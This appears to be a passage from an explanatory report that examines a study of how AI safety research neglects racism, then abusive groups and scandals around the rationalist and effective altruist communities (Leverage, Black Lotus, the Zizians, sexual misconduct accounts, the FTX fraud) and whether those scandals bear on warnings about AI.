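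In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Serena Oduro tested how far safety research neglects racism, using language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers in 2025.

| What the abstract contains | Safety (2,182 papers) | Ethics (4,226 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
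| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| An audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Black or African-diaspora communities by name | 0% | 1.8% |

The zero follows partly from the definitions, which classed most research on social bias as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and offers a check that does not depend on that classification. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The others included studies of safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that harmed speakers of African American English.

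Silva and Oduro link this neglect to the eugenic ancestry that Gebru and Torres describe, but the technical focus of the research explains their figures equally well. Most of the researchers were studying how models work, how to break them or how to train them, and they wrote equally little about race and the end of the world. More than a third of the safety abstracts mention no harm of any kind, and only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about control, deception, dangerous abilities or biological weapons.

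The neglect is real whatever caused it, and companies could correct some of it without deciding whether the movement descends from eugenics. Silva notes that the safety frameworks of Nvidia and Cohere already cover discrimination. Other companies could treat a filter that wrongly blocks one group of speakers as a safety failure, and test for it before release.

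## Why have abusive groups and scandals arisen around the community?

People who distrust the rationalists and effective altruists can point to recent events as well as eugenics. Former members have accused several small groups of psychological abuse, women have described sexual harassment and assault, effective altruism's best-known donor has gone to prison, and prosecutors have linked a breakaway group to six deaths. So far only the donor's case has ended in a conviction for a serious crime.

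### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011. The group wanted a complete theory of the human mind that would help its staff improve themselves and then the world. Ozy Brennan describes how the project went wrong in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk*, August 2025). Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with Leverage and similar groups, including former partners and clients.

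Leverage's "Connection Theory" was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Researchers drew charts of one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which someone resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. A person who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them, and end the relationship. When the theory proved incomplete, some researchers turned to bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but many later took the occult seriously. Even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about magic. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with rituals.

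Brennan's interviewees did not blame any one person. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might herself be losing sleep to panic attacks from sessions she had undergone. The interviewees described psychological harm rather than crime. Some of Leverage's teams stayed fairly normal until the end.

Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, had a dominant leader, Brent Dill. Brennan calls him an alleged rapist and reports that members spoke of sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs. One member thought that Dill's teaching that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives did more harm than either, and needed a long time to learn to trust people again. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) barred Dill from its events in 2018, after former partners publicly accused him.

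### The Zizians

Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate from Alaska, moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists. She came to believe that CFAR and MIRI discriminated against transgender women and misused donors' money. CFAR stopped inviting her after staff raised concerns about her behaviour, and in 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest against one of its events. Her associates, mostly vegan and transgender or non-binary, lived on boats and later in converted trucks on Curtis Lind's land in Vallejo, California.

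The press calls LaSota and her friends Zizians. Her lawyers say that she rejects the name and denies that they formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

| Date and place | Who died | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo | Emma Borhanian, an associate, whom Lind shot while several people were attacking him | Two associates face charges of murder and attempted murder, with a trial due in January 2027 |
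| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder in June 2026, and she denies involvement |
| January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder is awaiting trial for murder |
| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a border agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland |

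Two of the six dead belonged to the group. Lind survived the 2022 attack, in which someone ran a sword through him. Courthouse News (2025) reports that prosecutors charged two of his alleged attackers with Borhanian's murder on the theory that they were responsible for her death. Lind was due to testify against them when he was killed.

Youngblut could face the death penalty. September's hearing was the first in her case for more than a year, and the judge was worried about how slowly prosecutors were sharing evidence (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Youngblut's lawyers question the official version of the shooting (Keays 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*).

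LaSota faces state charges of trespassing and illegal gun and drug possession, and a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive. In 2025 Courthouse News reported that prosecutors had not charged her with any of the killings, and none of the charges ABC News listed in June 2026 was for a killing. A judge granted her lawyers' request to have her competence to stand trial evaluated. In November 2026 she was preparing to represent herself in the federal case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). No court has yet convicted anyone of any of the killings, although some reports present the suspects' guilt as established.

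### Accounts of sexual misconduct

In February 2023 *Time* published seven women's accounts of misconduct in effective altruism, ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Some said the movement's mostly male membership and the popularity of polyamory made misconduct easier to excuse. The next month *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported similar complaints from eight women in rationalist and AI safety circles, who said others had often played down their complaints.

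These are allegations, most of them against people the articles did not name, and no court has tested them. One man identified himself, apologised and resigned as a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and several other effective altruist organisations. The movement's community health team, which handles complaints, had known about his case since 2021. The Centre for Effective Altruism told *Time* that it had already banned some of the other accused men from its events.

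### The collapse of FTX

When Sam Bankman-Fried was a student, William MacAskill suggested to him that he might do the most good by earning money and giving it away, and he later went into finance. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, failed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and about $8 billion was missing. A year later, a New York jury convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Three of his closest colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against him.

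Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had promised about $160 million in grants during 2022. Its staff resigned together as FTX collapsed, and warned that many grants would probably never be paid. Some organisations lost money they had planned their year around. FTX's bankruptcy administrators could also demand back money that others had already spent. Effective Ventures agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX that year. The administrators also sought nearly $5 million from Lightcone, and the two sides later settled.

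*Time* reported in March 2023 that several leading effective altruists had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried in 2018, when about half the staff of his trading firm left after a dispute. They were told that he was dishonest and reckless. FTX did not yet exist, so the warnings could not have been about stolen deposits there, but they were a reason to examine his conduct more closely before making him the movement's most prominent example.

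Bankman-Fried's philosophy may have contributed to his fraud. Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm, testified that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his utilitarianism, the view that only the total amount of good matters. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2% (2 × 0.51 = 1.02), so after ten rounds the average outcome is 22% better, but the chance that anything still exists is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 800. People also commit fraud without any such theory, and Bankman-Fried told a *Vox* journalist after the collapse that some of his talk about ethics had been for show. Still, someone who reasons this way has unusually few reservations about breaking rules or taking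 extreme risks.

### Brennan's explanation

According to Brennan, Yudkowsky's Sequences seem to promise that people who learn an art of thinking better can solve their own problems and join the few who will shape humanity's future. Brennan thinks Yudkowsky himself has shown little interest in leading a cult, but the promise attracts people who want an authority to fix them and give them a part in shaping that future. Many are also poor, traumatised or mentally ill, and some are transgender people whose families have rejected them. People in these situations are easier to mistreat and have fewer places to go if they leave.

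The belief that AI may soon end the world makes the problem worse. Most people lack the skills to work on AI safety, so those who feel useless may attach themselves to any project that seems to help, or spend years trying to repair their own minds first. At Black Lotus, Dill persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, almost any sacrifice to cheer him up would be worthwhile. People at Leverage and among the Zizians felt they were some of the most important people who had ever lived, and one interviewee thought this made a quarrel over dishes and a gunfight with police seem about equally serious.

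Isolation removes the friends who might object. Leverage's researchers lived, worked and dated together, and Leverage provided their meals, transport and therapy. Its teams kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier ones could not see what was happening in the rest. When a follower complained about Dill, he consulted several others and sent whichever one agreed with him to talk to the complainer. If he asks four followers and each has a one-in-four chance of taking his side, there is a 68% chance that at least one will, and the complainer hears only from a follower who agrees with Dill.

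Rationalists also admire people who take ideas seriously, meaning that they act on an argument's conclusions even when doing so breaks the usual rules. Brennan thinks this explains the Zizians better than coercion does. Snyder, for instance, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. Members of the group had argued for years that a person should always escalate when threatened. The idea comes from a version of decision theory, the study of how to choose well. It resembles a government's policy of never paying ransoms, on the reasoning that nobody makes threats if everyone knows they don't work.

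The reasoning fails when the people making threats don't know about the policy of always fighting back. Suppose giving in to a threat does 10 units of harm and fighting does 100. Always fighting then reduces harm only if it prevents more than nine threats in ten. A landlord who wants his rent has probably never heard of the policy, and a border agent making a traffic stop certainly hasn't, so it prevents nothing and leads to a fight.

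This explanation has limits. Brennan could find no former Zizians to interview and calls the part of the article about them speculative. One interviewee did not think the Zizians fitted the pattern. Scholars of abusive groups usually treat beliefs as excuses for control through fear, exhaustion and isolation. Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their case the beliefs came first, but people who pride themselves on acting from ideas would probably say so either way.

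### Groups that stayed healthy

Other rationalists held the same beliefs, lived together and came to no harm. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He used to get out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned, found a job, and now gives part of his income to charity. Another person remembered scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok, writing a novel and helping someone immigrate.

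People from the damaged groups described daily life that included ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to betray one's comrades. Brennan concludes that groups tend to stay healthy when they work on something outside themselves that can visibly fail. Programmers can see whether a program runs, but nobody can prove that a friend has no hidden selfish motive. Even within Leverage, the team developing a cryptocurrency was healthier than the teams that spent their days examining one another. CFAR taught psychological techniques too, but it tried them on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help.

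The comparison is persuasive because the groups had roughly the same beliefs. But Brennan did not choose them at random, and the causation may be partly reversed, since people already in trouble are more likely to spend ten hours discussing it.

Similar groups have formed without any theory of AI. Synanon, a Californian drug rehabilitation programme founded in 1958, made its members criticise one another in long, harsh group sessions. In 1978 two of its members put a rattlesnake in the mailbox of a lawyer who had won a case against it.

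### Are such cases unusually common?

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups seem to have hurt nobody. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just "more interestingly dysfunctional". Nobody has the figures to settle whether that is true.

If every charge is proved, members of the Zizians killed four people outside their group. That is about 2.4 killings per 100,000 people a year if the rationalist community has had 10,000 members at any given time since 2009, or 7.8 if it has had 3,000, about as many as answered LessWrong's largest survey. The American murder rate over those years was between 4 and 7, so whether the community looks safer or more dangerous than the country depends on who counts as a member. Other university graduates are a fairer comparison, and they rarely kill anyone,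 so by that standard the rate looks high. But all four killings are linked to one small circle, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the community.

The evidence on sexual misconduct is even thinner. A 2019 survey of 33 American universities found that about 13% of students had experienced nonconsensual sexual contact since enrolling. No comparable survey covers the rationalists, and the number of women who spoke to two magazines cannot be used to estimate a rate. There is enough evidence to say that the community has had serious cases and has sometimes handled them badly, but not that it is worse than other young, mostly male groups whose members live and work together.

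### What has changed since

Effective Ventures decided to split up, so that 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and its other projects would become independent organisations with their own boards. That should make it harder for one scandal to threaten all of them, and gives each board less to supervise. A law firm that investigated for Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known of Bankman-Fried's fraud. But Effective Ventures published only a summary, and some effective altruists still want a public account of who heard the 2018 warnings and what they did about them.

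Complaints still go mostly to people inside the movement, who may know both the accuser and the accused. Sometimes a volunteer investigates. In 2023 Ben Pace of Lightcone spent months investigating Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation whose staff had lived and travelled with their employers, and published former employees' complaints of mistreatment. Nonlinear replied at great length that much of the account was false. An outside body with trained investigators would have been fairer to everyone involved.

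Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and to have several friends who are not rationalists. Brennan also says the community should be honest with newcomers about their chances of finding a job in AI safety and stop treating everyone else's life as pointless. It should also discuss "ethical injunctions", which are things a person should not do, such as murder, even when there seems to be a very good argument for them.

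### Do the scandals discredit the warnings about AI?

How people behaved in a Vallejo truck yard has no bearing on whether a machine could escape human control. Hinton and Bengio came to fear this without joining any of these groups, and most people who share their fears have never had contact with one.

One of Brennan's rules does apply to arguments about AI. The longer and more abstract a chain of reasoning is, the less people should believe it, particularly if it concludes that nothing else matters. This is a reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain, since that conclusion depends on every step being correct. It is a much weaker objection to the view that a 5% or 10% risk deserves attention, and no objection to measurements of what AI systems can already do.

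Brennan also observes that the rationalists' clearest successes, such as their work on Covid-19 and their early warnings about AI, concerned events in the world rather than human nature. Their failures were mostly misjudgments of people. This matters for AI because much of the community's strategy has relied on judging people, above all on deciding which founders to trust to build AGI carefully. Effective altruists who had known Bankman-Fried for years misjudged him, so their confidence in the head of an AI laboratory is a poor substitute for outside auditors and enforceable rules.
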